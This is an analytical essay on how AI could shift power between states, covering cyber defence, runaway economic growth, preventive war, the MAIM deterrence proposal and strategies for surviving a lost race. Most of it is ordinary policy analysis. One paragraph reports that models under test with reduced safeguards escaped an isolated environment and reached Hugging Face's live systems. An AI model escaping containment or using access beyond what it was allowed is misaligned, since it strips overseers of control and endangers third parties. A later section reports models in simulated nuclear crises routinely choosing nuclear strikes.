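Most attacks so far give little support to the view that a state without the best models can't defend its networks. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC has seen many more AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, but none that used new kinds of weakness. The agency thinks ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of them. It gives the example of a forgotten access key, which might once have gone unnoticed for years but which an AI agent can find in minutes.

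A state can delete old keys, install updates and require a second login step without a frontier model, but it needs competent staff and managers who listen to them. Even rich institutions fall short. The European Commission confirmed a cyber attack in October 2026 that reportedly used Artex, an AI hacking tool available to both criminals and governments.

The NCSC can only count attacks that someone noticed. Today's AI hacking tools are noisy, but a capable state using a secret flaw would try hard to stay hidden, and would probably save its best methods for a war. The agency's findings are therefore good evidence about criminals and ordinary spying, but weaker on what the strongest state could do with a serious effort.

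Dependent states also benefit when others fix flaws in shared software. The head of the NCSC says that the Linux kernel project fixed more than a thousand flaws in a single month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Linux runs servers worldwide, so a ministry in Nairobi can install the same fixes as a bank in New York for free. These fixes don't cover software that a government wrote for its own tax office or power stations. A leading state might also find a flaw in shared software and keep it secret, as the National Security Agency did before WannaCry.

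The number of fixes is becoming a burden. After the Zero Energy test, the NCSC advised organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and to install patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). A hospital with two technicians will struggle to do that every day. AI could help them decide which patches matter most, but they must be careful about letting it act alone. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) relays a warning from the NCSC's Dave Chismon that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. If an attacker's agent crashes a server by mistake, the attacker loses little, but the same mistake by a hospital's agent could delay an operation. The leading states face this problem too.

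Open-weight models are cheap and good enough for much of a defender's daily work, such as sorting through security logs and reviewing code. The Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on AISI's tests of individual hacking skills. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid about $6 per task for GLM-5.2 and about $15 for Opus 4.6.

Open-weight models have also helped against a more advanced attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several of its most capable models with reduced safeguards when they escaped an environment the company believed was isolated. They reached the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face fought them off with the help of open-weight models. The open-weight models evidently did not prevent the intrusion, but they seem to have helped limit it.

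The claim is more convincing for a well-protected network under attack by a leading state. Such a network has few forgotten keys, so the attacker has to find unfixed flaws, which the best models are better at. With a lead of several months, a state could collect these flaws before a dependent state's models were good enough to find them. It would have longer to do so if the United States and China stopped sharing their best models, or if one of them pulled much further ahead. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore regard a trailing model as minimum protection that falls short of parity.

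A leading state could also attack many more targets at once. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that a shortage of skilled hackers used to limit the number of attacks, and that AI is removing this limit. AISI paid $42 for each successful Kimi attack in its simulations, and at that rate ten thousand successes would cost $420,000. Real networks would cost more to break into, but a state with plenty of computing power could try every hospital, bank and water company in a small country in the same week. The small country might have only a few hundred people able to respond. In 2022, a ransomware campaign against Costa Rica's government led the country to declare a national emergency.

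Breaking into a network is still easier than using that access to subdue a country. In December 2015, Russian hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine. Workers went to the substations and switched the power back on by hand within about six hours. Automated grids without manual controls could take much longer to restore, especially if the attacker was also bombing them.

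## Whether one country could outgrow all the others

A country could dominate the others without attacking anyone if its economy became so much larger that they could no longer compete. It could outspend all of them on weapons and research, buy up their companies and land, and dictate the terms of trade. Tom Davidson examines this possibility in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. He sees it as a peaceful route to a decisive strategic advantage, but calls his conclusions tentative.

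A larger economy does not by itself give a country control over nuclear-armed rivals. The American economy is already about fifteen times as large as Russia's and roughly a thousand times as large as North Korea's, yet Washington can't dictate to either. Economic dominance would most directly threaten states without nuclear weapons, at least until the dominant country could afford to defeat a nuclear deterrent.

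### When growth speeds up

In recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially, with output rising by about the same percentage each year. If two countries both grow at 3%, the one that starts with 60% of their combined output will still have 60% a century later.

Davidson expects AGI to end this pattern if it can also run robots that do physical work. A country can't turn extra output directly into extra workers today. With AGI it could build more chips and robots, which would produce more output, which would pay for still more chips and robots. The growth rate would then rise as the economy got bigger. He illustrates this with the equation

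*Y*(*t*) = *Y*<sub>0</sub> / (1 − *kY*<sub>0</sub>*t*),

where *Y*<sub>0</sub> is output at the start, *t* is the number of years, and *k* sets how strongly size raises growth. At any moment the growth rate is *k* times current output, so a country with twice the output grows twice as fast. Suppose the leader starts with an output of 60, the follower starts with 40, and *k* is 0.0005.

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share | Leader's annual growth rate at that moment |
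|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 3% |
| 20 | 150 | 67 | 69% | 7.5% |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% | 30% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% | 300% |

In the first twenty years the leader's share rises by only nine percentage points, so the follower might see little reason to worry. Thirteen years later, a military budget of 2% of the leader's output would be larger than the follower's entire output. The follower's own output has nearly tripled by then, so its people could be richer than ever but unable to defend themselves.

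Unlike real economies, the two countries in the example don't trade or copy each other, and neither runs short of energy or minerals. They also get the technology at the same moment, whereas a real leader would have it first. The equation gives the leader infinite output after 33 years and four months, so it can only describe a limited period. Davidson thinks economies would have to double every couple of years for one country to end up with nearly all the world's output. He finds it plausible that they could eventually double in weeks.

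Whether growth accelerates depends partly on how quickly research gets harder. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives a simple model of AI improving its own software. If *A* is the efficiency of the software and *C* is the computing power used for the research, then

d*A*/d*t* = δ*C*<sup>λ</sup>*A*<sup>1+λ−β</sup>.

Here δ is a constant, λ measures how much extra progress comes from extra research labour, and β measures how fast discoveries get harder to make. If λ is larger than β, the exponent on *A* is above one and progress accelerates even with a fixed supply of chips. Davidson's equation describes growth of the same kind, with an exponent of two. With an exponent below one, larger economies would grow more slowly, and the follower would gain on the leader.

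Tasks that AI can't do could also stop the acceleration. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explains that such tasks take up a growing share of the cost of research until they determine how fast research can go. If AI did nine-tenths of a project instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the project would still take at least a tenth as long as before.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) is more optimistic about speed, arguing that AI's total cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times faster than humanity's and that this could produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes the sceptics' reply that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they raise growth.

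### Trade and foreign suppliers

Countries that trade grow partly as a single economy, so the size of the trading bloc matters more than the size of each member. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If every country got AGI at the same time, the others could trade among themselves and outgrow the United States. Davidson concludes that a country would need more than half of world output to outgrow the others.

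He thinks a lead in AI could take the United States past that point. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. The American share is already about a quarter, so it can't rise eightfold. The comparison only works if the ratio of American output to everyone else's rises eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, which would give the United States a 73% share.

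Britain is a weak precedent for one country producing more than half of world output. The economist Angus Maddison estimated that its share peaked at about a tenth, and that the United States overtook it in the 1870s. A bloc could more plausibly pass half, because the United States and its allies already produce more than that together.

Even a very large economy depends on foreign suppliers. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a country without access to them would have to rediscover decades of engineering. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade would cut every country's output to a third. The leading country would keep its share of world output, and if its economy doubled every year, it would recover in about nineteen months. It could also cut back trade gradually, or threaten to stop trading to get a better deal.

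His reply assumes that both sides lose equally. But if a leader with 60% of world output lost nine-tenths of its production because it lacked essential machines, while the others lost two-thirds, its share would fall to 31%. A supplier like ASML could also refuse the leader's terms and wait for a rival AI developer to catch up, which might take only a few months.

### Copying the leader

The best objection to Davidson's argument is technological diffusion, the spread of a technology from its inventors to others by trade, copying or theft. A follower can start from a finished product instead of having to find out what works, as the inventor did. Japan and later China grew much faster than the United States for decades partly because they could adopt existing technology.

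AI has spread in the same way. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. When OpenAI announced o1, which reasons at length before answering, it published a graph showing how performance rose with the computing power used for each answer. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made such models much easier to reproduce. He also thinks it is unrealistic to stop countries from getting a foreign chip or robot and taking it apart.

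Companies in the leading country would have good reasons to spread its technology. AI labour is worth most when combined with factories, workers and raw materials, and most of those are outside the United States. An American AI system might teach workers in a German factory to build better robots, and those robots would be in Germany. If several American AI companies competed for the work, the German firm might also keep most of the profit.

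To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid its own companies from making many of their most profitable sales, and risk losing the business to China. It showed in June 2026 that it could cut foreigners off from particular models, but withholding a whole generation of machines would be far harder. Davidson therefore thinks a leader could outgrow the world only through a large and well-coordinated effort, most likely by a bloc of the United States and its allies that extended today's controls on AI chips. A small group that had seized power in the leading country might also do it, since it could ignore the companies' objections.

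Faster AI progress could make diffusion much less protective. If progress became ten times faster and Chinese models still trailed by seven months, their average lag since 2023, the gap would equal almost six years of progress at today's pace. If progress became a hundred times faster, the gap would equal 58 years.

The lag might shrink, because AI could speed up copying too. Engineers without AI would take as long as ever to understand a foreign robot, which might be obsolete by the time they finished. With AI nearly as good as the leader's, they could work much faster, and they would have clues that the inventors lacked. A follower's access to good models could then matter more than the size of its economy.

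So far, followers have stayed close behind the leading AI developers on far smaller budgets. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Yet open-weight models were only about four months behind in early 2026, a gap similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's index. This is good evidence about how AI capabilities spread at today's pace of progress, but weaker evidence about a period when AI does most of the research.

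### Coalitions, companies and space

Some members of a coalition that outgrew everyone else might later outgrow the rest of the coalition. Davidson imagines a hundred people who each control 1% of output. Fifty-one of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, but then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who expected this might refuse to join the first bloc.

Davidson replies that a shared ideology might hold a coalition together, or that its members might use AI to make binding promises. He adds that a single country is less likely to split, because its government can stop half the economy from breaking away. The point about single countries is convincing, but ideology looks less dependable. The United States has put tariffs on its democratic allies, and its June 2026 order at first made no exception for them.

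A company would be easier to coordinate than a country, but it would start with much less capital. Suppose a company had a monopoly on frontier AI and owned $1 trillion of robots and factories, while the rest of the world had about $400 trillion of physical capital. To overtake the rest of the world in nine months, before a rival caught up, the company would have to double its capital every month. Davidson first expected doubling to take about a year just after AGI, though he has since come to see a faster pace as more plausible.

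Unclaimed resources could also let a country pull ahead. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured the rest could in theory produce vastly more than all the others. If each country took a share of space in proportion to its economy, the relative sizes of their economies would not change, but a temporary lead could become permanent. Suppose a country had 90% of world output when new inventions ran out. Its rivals would normally catch up, but they could not if it already owned 90% of the solar system's resources.

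The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids countries from claiming territory in space, but nobody could force a dominant state to obey it. The bigger doubt is whether being first would let a country take much more than its share, a question Davidson leaves open.

### RAND's model of a lasting lead

In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) built a fuller model of two competing blocs to find out when an early lead fades and when it compounds. A bloc has a decisive economic advantage if its lead keeps widening until the follower can no longer catch up through its own policies, barring a large outside shock. Sytsma does not claim that the leader could then make others obey.

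The model tracks the gaps between the blocs in the quality of their AI (*x*), in how widely their economies use it (*z*) and in their hardware (*h*). When investment responds slowly, Sytsma adds a gap in other capital, such as factories. The gaps are logarithms, so zero means that the blocs are equal. Once the initial head start has faded, and if hardware is plentiful, the gaps in quality and use change as follows:

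dΔ*x*/d*t* = λ<sub>*x*</sub>Δ*x* + βΔ*z*

dΔ*z*/d*t* = ρΔ*x* + λ<sub>*z*</sub>Δ*z*

In this model, β measures how much the AI improves through use, and ρ measures how much use grows as the AI improves. A negative λ means a gap tends to close, for instance because rivals copy the leader. A positive λ<sub>*x*</sub> means better AI speeds up its own improvement, as in an intelligence explosion.

A lead can also grow without an intelligence explosion, if βρ is larger than λ<sub>*x*</sub>λ<sub>*z*</sub>. In one of Sytsma's scenarios, both λs are −0.2 and both β and ρ are 0.9, so βρ is 0.81 and λ<sub>*x*</sub>λ<sub>*z*</sub> is 0.04. Learning from use outweighs copying, and the lead grows. In another, both λs are −0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. The lead fades because βρ is only 0.005, while λ<sub>*x*</sub>λ<sub>*z*</sub> is 0.0625.

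China may already have such a loop. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that China's open models reinforce its industrial dominance.

Sytsma studies four cases, which combine plentiful or scarce hardware with fast or slow investment. With plentiful hardware and fast investment, a gap in AI quickly becomes a gap in income. If investment is slow instead, the income gap appears later, but this does not change whether the lead lasts. If hardware is scarce and investment is fast, the shortage holds the leader back at first. But the leader can spend its extra income on more chips and data centres than its rival can afford, so the shortage can end up protecting its lead. When hardware is scarce and investment is slow, the same process can still happen gradually.

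Nobody knows the true values of these parameters, so Sytsma ran 4,000 twenty-year simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader got a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. In about a fifth of the runs, the blocs moved back towards equality. In about half, the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's. That share ranged from 39% with a three-month head start and slow investment to 62% with a two-year head start and fast investment. In the remaining runs the gap was growing slowly, and after twenty years the leader was on average only about 30% richer.

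The figure of one half depends on the range of inputs Sytsma chose, so it is not a probability. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had a positive λ<sub>*x*</sub>, meaning that AI progress fed on itself. Sytsma drew λ<sub>*x*</sub> evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so it was positive in about five-eighths of all runs. Roughly 78% of those runs reached a hundredfold gap, compared with 5 or 6% of the others. The top of the range also depends on guesses, including that a quarter of the leader's extra speed would survive copying. Someone who doubts that AI progress will feed on itself can accept the model and still expect extreme dominance to be rare.

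Sytsma then tested whether the follower could stop the leader. In each hundredfold run, he went back to the point when the leader was five times richer and tried two kinds of response. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's supply of chips and slows its building of infrastructure. "Ecosystem containment" uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets.

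| Follower's response | Strength | Hundredfold gap avoided, with self-improving AI | Hundredfold gap avoided, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3% | 30% |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6% | 68% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 1% | 19% |

Starting earlier generally helped the follower more than acting more forcefully later. Against self-improving AI, strong denial prevented a hundredfold gap in about a quarter of cases if the follower started early, roughly twice the success rate of starting when the gap was already fivefold. Without self-improving AI, leads took longer to become extreme, which gave the follower more time.

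This advice is hard to follow. Denial works only if the lagging country controls something the leader needs, as China does with many refined rare earths, and most countries control nothing comparable. A government that acts early must also accept the downsides before it can know whether the lead would have faded anyway.

Sytsma's simulations make the strong assumptions that AI can do any job a person can and that it stays under its owners' control. The simulated economy makes only one product, trade has no explicit role, and no alliances form against the leader. Sytsma shows that a decisive advantage remains possible if AI is only a partial substitute for people. He also notes that if copying got easier as the gap widened, the lead would level off at some very large size.

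The same bloc also starts ahead or level in everything. In reality, the United States leads in private investment but China leads in robots, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026).

### A second Great Divergence

The Great Divergence is historians' term for the period when industrialising countries pulled ahead of the rest of the world economically. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a January paper by the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, examines whether AI could cause another. The paper also promotes the president's AI policy, so its praise for American leadership warrants some caution.

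The paper's evidence shows a wide gap between countries in resources and a narrower one in models. It cites a Microsoft finding that Israel, the furthest behind of the seven countries with a model in the top 200, was only 11 months behind the frontier. Middle-income countries accounted for half of all AI use in 2024, and low-income countries for less than 1%.

The Council excludes AGI from its analysis, so the paper does not test Davidson's argument. Most of the estimates it collects concern AI that replaces only part of human labour. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise American output by 0.9 to 1.6% over ten years, while the highest estimate, in a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, is 20 to 45%. Even if the United States gained 45% and no other country gained anything, its share of world output would rise only from 25% to about 33%.

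American output would have to triple relative to everyone else's to reach half of the world total. That would take less than five years if the United States grew by 30% a year and the rest of the world by 3%. If the United States grew by 5% a year, it would take 57 years.

The Council thinks recent investment seems to rule out the lowest estimates, because spending on AI added 1.3% to American output, at an annual rate, in the first half of 2025. This argument is weak because a new data centre counts towards output when a company builds it, even if it never makes anyone more productive. Acemoglu's estimate concerns productivity, and the Council notes in a footnote that the 1.3% excludes any productivity gains.

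Most economists expect growth much closer to Acemoglu's figure than to an explosion. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) converts the middle of his range into 0.12% of extra growth a year, whereas Aschenbrenner suggested growth could reach 30% a year or more by 2030. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute and its partners surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public. The median forecast in every group was American growth of 2.5% a year, compared with the usual medium-term forecast of 2%. The survey closed in February 2026, and AI has advanced a great deal since.

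Poorer countries could fall far behind even if no single country outgrew the world. Mali's income per person was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today, according to *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), an essay from the American philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. Mali did get the new technology, but much later. The same delay leaves a larger income gap when the leading economies grow faster. If everyone grows at 2% a year, a country ten years behind the leader is 18% poorer. If everyone grows at 18%, it is about 80% poorer.

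Access to a chatbot would not remove this delay. Poor countries got the internet only about six years after rich ones, but the gap in how intensively the two groups use new technologies has been widening. Low wages are one reason. A robot that costs $50,000 a year saves money if it replaces a worker paid $65,000 in Seattle, but not one paid $2,000 in Lilongwe, Malawi. Coefficient Giving estimates that if machine costs halve every three years, a country where machines are ten times as expensive relative to wages as in another will automate about ten years later.

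If growth then stayed high everywhere, the gap could last indefinitely. It would close if the boost proved temporary, or if poorer countries later grew faster than the leaders. The forecast also assumes that robots will be able to do most physical work, from cooking to construction. If they can't, poorer countries could specialise in that work, and their many young people would be an advantage.

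## Shifts in power and the temptation of preventive war

A state that expects a rival to outgrow it, or to learn how to find its submarines, may start a preventive war, fighting now to avoid facing a stronger rival later. Japan's attack on the United States in December 1941 was partly preventive. Japanese planners expected their navy's strength to fall from about 70% of the American navy's in 1941 to about 30% by 1944, and an American oil embargo was draining their fuel reserves. They doubted they could win a long war, but thought waiting would be worse.

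Unlike a preventive war, a pre-emptive war is started by a state that believes an enemy is about to attack. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND notes that pre-emptive war may be legal but preventive war usually isn't.

### Does a large gap make war more likely?

According to balance-of-power theory, war is less likely when rival states or alliances are about equally strong, because neither side can expect an easy victory. If one state gets far ahead, the others should arm themselves or join forces against it. On this view, a large AI gap would make war more likely.

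The political scientist A. F. K. Organski argued nearly the opposite in *World Politics* (1958). In his power transition theory, peace is most secure when one state is much stronger than all the others, because the weaker states can't hope to beat it and it already gets most of what it wants. War becomes likely when a fast-growing state that dislikes the existing international rules becomes about as strong as the state that upholds them. In *The War Ledger* (1980), Organski and Jacek Kugler tested the theory on the strongest powers since 1860. They found major wars only in periods when one power was overtaking another, and in only about half of those. Their sample had about twenty periods, so the result is suggestive at best. The United States overtook Britain peacefully, which supporters of the theory attribute to Americans being fairly content with the order Britain had built.

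If Organski was right, the most dangerous AI rivalry is between the United States and China, and wars between either of them and a small, far weaker country should be rare. But a weak state may avoid war only because it gives in. In March 1939, Hermann Göring threatened to bomb Prague, and the Czechoslovak president let German troops occupy what was left of his country almost without a fight.

Organski was thinking of industrialisation, which changes the ranking of states over decades. An intelligence explosion might change it within a year or two, leaving governments far less time to renegotiate alliances, borders and trade.

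### Why a rising state's promises are hard to believe

Wars kill people and destroy wealth, so two states should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why they sometimes fail. One reason is that each side knows its own strength and has an incentive to exaggerate it. Another is that a state may be unable to commit to keeping a deal. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) showed that a large, rapid shift in power can cause a war even if both sides know everything about each other.

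Suppose two states divide 100 units of wealth a year for four years. Either can start a war, which costs each side 10, and the winner takes all the wealth from then on. One of the states is declining. If it fights now, it wins with probability 0.5, so war is worth

0.5 × 400 − 10 = 190.

An even split would give each state 200 over the four years, so both would prefer it to war. But suppose the declining state's chance of winning falls to 0.1 after the first year. Fighting then would bring it only

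0.1 × 300 − 10 = 20,

and the rising state would have no reason to offer it more. Even if the rising state gave up all 100 in the first year, the declining state could expect only 120 from peace. It does better by fighting now. Hard bargaining would not change this, because the rising state would rather fight in the second year than give up more than 40.

The rising state would like to avoid a war in the first year, so it would promise an even split. A year later, though, it could take 280 of the remaining 300 instead of the 150 it had agreed to, and no court could stop it. This is called the commitment problem, in which a state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself not to exploit its future strength.

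If the declining state's chance of winning stayed at 0.5, neither side would have to trust the other, because in the second year fighting would be worth 140 to each of them and continuing to split the wealth evenly would be worth 150.

The speed of the decline matters as well as its size. If the chance fell from 0.5 to 0.2 after one year, peace would be worth at most 170, so the declining state would fight. If it fell to 0.2 over three years, the rising state could pay enough each year to keep the peace.

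| Year | Declining state's chance of winning | Value to it of fighting that year | Payment it needs that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 190 | 80 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 110 | 60 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 50 | 40 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 10 | 10 |

The payments add up to 190, so the declining state would do no better by fighting. The rising state would keep 210, which is 20 more than it could expect from a war in the first year.

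The declining state would also choose peace if war did more than 100 in damage to each side, even if its chance of winning fell to 0.1 after a year, because it could take the first year's 100 and accept nothing later. Nuclear weapons can do that much damage. But the example assumes that the worst outcome of peace is getting nothing. A government that expected a stronger rival to kill its people might accept almost any losses to prevent that.

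*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the same reasoning to Ukraine. Ukraine might give up some territory for a ceasefire, but without security guarantees it could not be sure that Russia wouldn't take more in a few years, and then more again.

### When an attack on an AI project would look worthwhile

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether AGI could create this kind of pressure. The newsletter Import AI lists the four factors they consider:

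1. What kind of shift in power leaders expect.
2. How well an attack would work.
3. How much the attack would cost.
4. Whether leaders think that conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway.

The worked example makes the second of these too easy, because in it winning the war settles everything for good. An attack on an AI project might only delay it. Mueller lists possible targets, including laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power lines, the models themselves and the people who build them. The attacker could use missiles, hacking, sabotage, assassination or propaganda. But the American AI industry is large and spread across many companies, and if one data centre were destroyed, the surviving researchers would still know how to train a model. A middle-sized country with one national laboratory and two large data centres would be much easier to set back.

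The risks of a preventive attack also depend on the target. Bombing data centres in the United States or China could start a nuclear war. States have usually chosen weaker targets for preventive attacks, as Israel did in Iraq and Syria and the United States did when it bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

Burdette and Demelash examine three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. That seems right, because leaders would have to expect a huge shift in power, believe that an attack could stop it with bearable losses, and see little hope of living with a stronger rival. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion. They also find in both versions that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

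This is bad for weaker states, because the attacker would then be the leader. A state that already had AGI would know the technology worked, and might have better weapons and better defences against retaliation. In the late 1940s the United States had a nuclear monopoly to protect and decided against preventive war, but it doubted that it could win one easily.

The state that is behind may also have good reasons to wait. Mueller suggests that China might prefer to let American companies do the expensive research, then copy it and put it to use faster. An attack would slow the work that Chinese spies were trying to steal. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

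### What leaders believe about AI

Leaders decide whether to attack based on what they expect AI to do, so a false belief could cause a war as easily as a true one. Mueller therefore thinks beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than how close anyone is to building it. Burdette and Demelash find that the risk of war is highest when leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect the change to be fast and the first state's advantage to last. Import AI points out a dilemma for people who advise governments. Officials need to know how powerful AI might become, but the more convinced they are of its power, the more tempting an attack may look.

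RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants discussed how the United States should respond if China reached AGI first. Their views on whether being first would bring a lasting advantage affected how seriously they considered options that could destabilise relations with China. Those who worried more about falling behind than about AI's dangers to humanity tended to recommend acting against Chinese AI. Although participants faced no real consequences, the exercise supports Mueller's view that expectations drive decisions.

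Chinese leaders may not share the American fear of losing a race to superintelligence. According to *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, China will probably watch American AI development closely, and American companies probably cannot keep their technical progress secret. But the paper also notes that a larger share of influential people in China seem to doubt that today's type of model will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, China might realise the danger too late to do much about it, or panic when it does.

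Experts disagree about whether uncertainty makes war more likely. Sarah Kreps, in the same collection as Mueller's chapter, argues that the main danger is a long period in which states don't know how advanced their rivals are and may miscalculate. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in another chapter, think uncertainty about how large a lead is and how long it will last discourages dramatic action. Both views can be true because they concern different kinds of uncertainty. A state that doubts AGI will be decisive has less reason to start a war over it. But two states that disagree about which of them would win a war today will find it harder to agree on a settlement.

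Mueller advises leading states not to exaggerate what AGI will do for their armed forces. He admits that governments have little control over such exaggeration, since AI companies make large claims to attract investors.

### Nuclear crises between language models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how AI models behave when power is shifting. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself. Every turn, both sides announced their intentions and then privately chose an action, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one.

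At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times, twice because of a simulated accident. After a nuclear threat or strike, the other side reduced its aggression only a quarter of the time. The models never used any of their eight options for making concessions, even when they were losing. In every game about a shift in power, they argued that they had to act before the balance changed.

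These results are weak evidence about governments. The models may have referred to a closing window of opportunity because they had read in their instructions that the chance might not come again. The instructions also described one of the leaders as tolerant of risk. Twelve of the games had a deadline, which seems to have greatly affected GPT-5.2's behavior. It used nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline but rarely in games without one. Real governments seldom face a date on which the contest ends and someone declares a winner.

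A model also has no family in a target city and no cabinet that can refuse to go along with it. Human leaders have been through several nuclear crises since 1945 without using nuclear weapons, though Payne warns that this may be partly luck. Twenty-one games across seven scenarios is a small sample, and Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial. Newer models may also behave differently.

The results would matter more if leaders asked such models for advice during a crisis, since describing the situation differently might turn cautious advice into a recommendation to strike. For now, AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* seems right that the danger comes from humans rather than AI.

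### Threatening to sabotage a bid for dominance

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the AI company Scale AI) proposed using the threat of preventive attack to keep the peace. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the "mutual assured destruction" of nuclear deterrence. If one state bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start with covert hacking and, if that failed, bomb the data centres. Since every state would expect this, none would try. The three think AI projects are so easy to sabotage that this kind of deterrence already exists.

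MAIM is an answer to the commitment problem. China would not have to believe a promise about how the United States would use superintelligence, because China could stop the United States from building it. In the worked example, the declining state could keep its chance of winning at 0.5 without fighting a war.

This works only if the rival finds out about the project in time and recognises it as a bid for dominance. But companies release better models every few months, and nothing clearly marks the point at which ordinary progress becomes a threat. A state that waited for proof might act too late, but acting early could mean bombing a company that was only improving a commercial product. A government could announce a red line, such as a certain amount of computing power. But Mueller notes that this would let an opponent safely go right up to the line, and that American and Russian leaders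 have often failed to act when others crossed their red lines.

The sabotage might not stay limited. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) examines the proposal, and Mueller later cites it when he compares an exchange of sabotage to a chess player giving up a rook to take a queen. A state that is losing the race would gladly sacrifice its best AI project to wreck the leader's. The leader therefore can't prevent sabotage just by threatening to respond in kind. It has to threaten something worse, which makes a wider war more likely.

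A state can't reveal the software it would use for sabotage, because the target would then fix the flaws it exploits. The leading state may therefore underestimate the threat and carry on. If a rival attacks, the leading state may not know whom to blame. An attacker that expects to stay hidden has little reason to fear punishment, though Mueller thinks attacks small enough to hide will often do less damage.

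*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls MAIM compelling but rejects a world in which great powers threaten to attack each other to control AI. It proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead.

MAIM would protect most weaker states only as a side effect. They don't have the spies to watch a frontier laboratory or the weapons to destroy its data centres, so they would have to rely on the United States and China to stop each other. A balance between those two would not prevent either from dominating everyone else.

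### Making a lost race survivable

A state has less reason to start a preventive war if it expects to survive losing the AI race. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States prepare to survive a loss instead of relying entirely on being first. The country would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled military capabilities as they appeared. The strategy is not meant to win the race or slow it down. It draws on the measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, when each side could absorb an attack and still respond.

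In the worked example, this kind of preparation would raise the declining state's chance of winning after the first year. If that chance fell from 0.5 only to 0.35, instead of to 0.1, peace would be worth up to 195 even if the rising state bargained as hard as it could, so the declining state would have no reason to fight.

Defences also make a preventive attack less likely to succeed. A country can hide its data centres, put them underground or build spare ones, including in allied countries. In his 2025 chapter, Mueller points out that the country has to pay for most of this in advance, and that an attacker will look for whatever is left unprotected. Private companies may resist measures that slow them down. Defences also do little to deter an attacker who risks almost nothing by trying, because a state might try to hack a laboratory even with only a tiny chance of success.

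Rideout conflicts with MAIM because MAIM needs AI projects that rivals can sabotage, and Rideout would make sabotage harder. If China were relying on its ability to cripple an American project, it might see new underground data centres as a reason to act before they were finished. Mueller recognises the general conflict between protecting an AI industry to deter attack and leaving it exposed to reassure rivals. Still, he thinks most protective measures threaten others much less than ordinary weapons do, since a buried data centre can't be used to invade another country.

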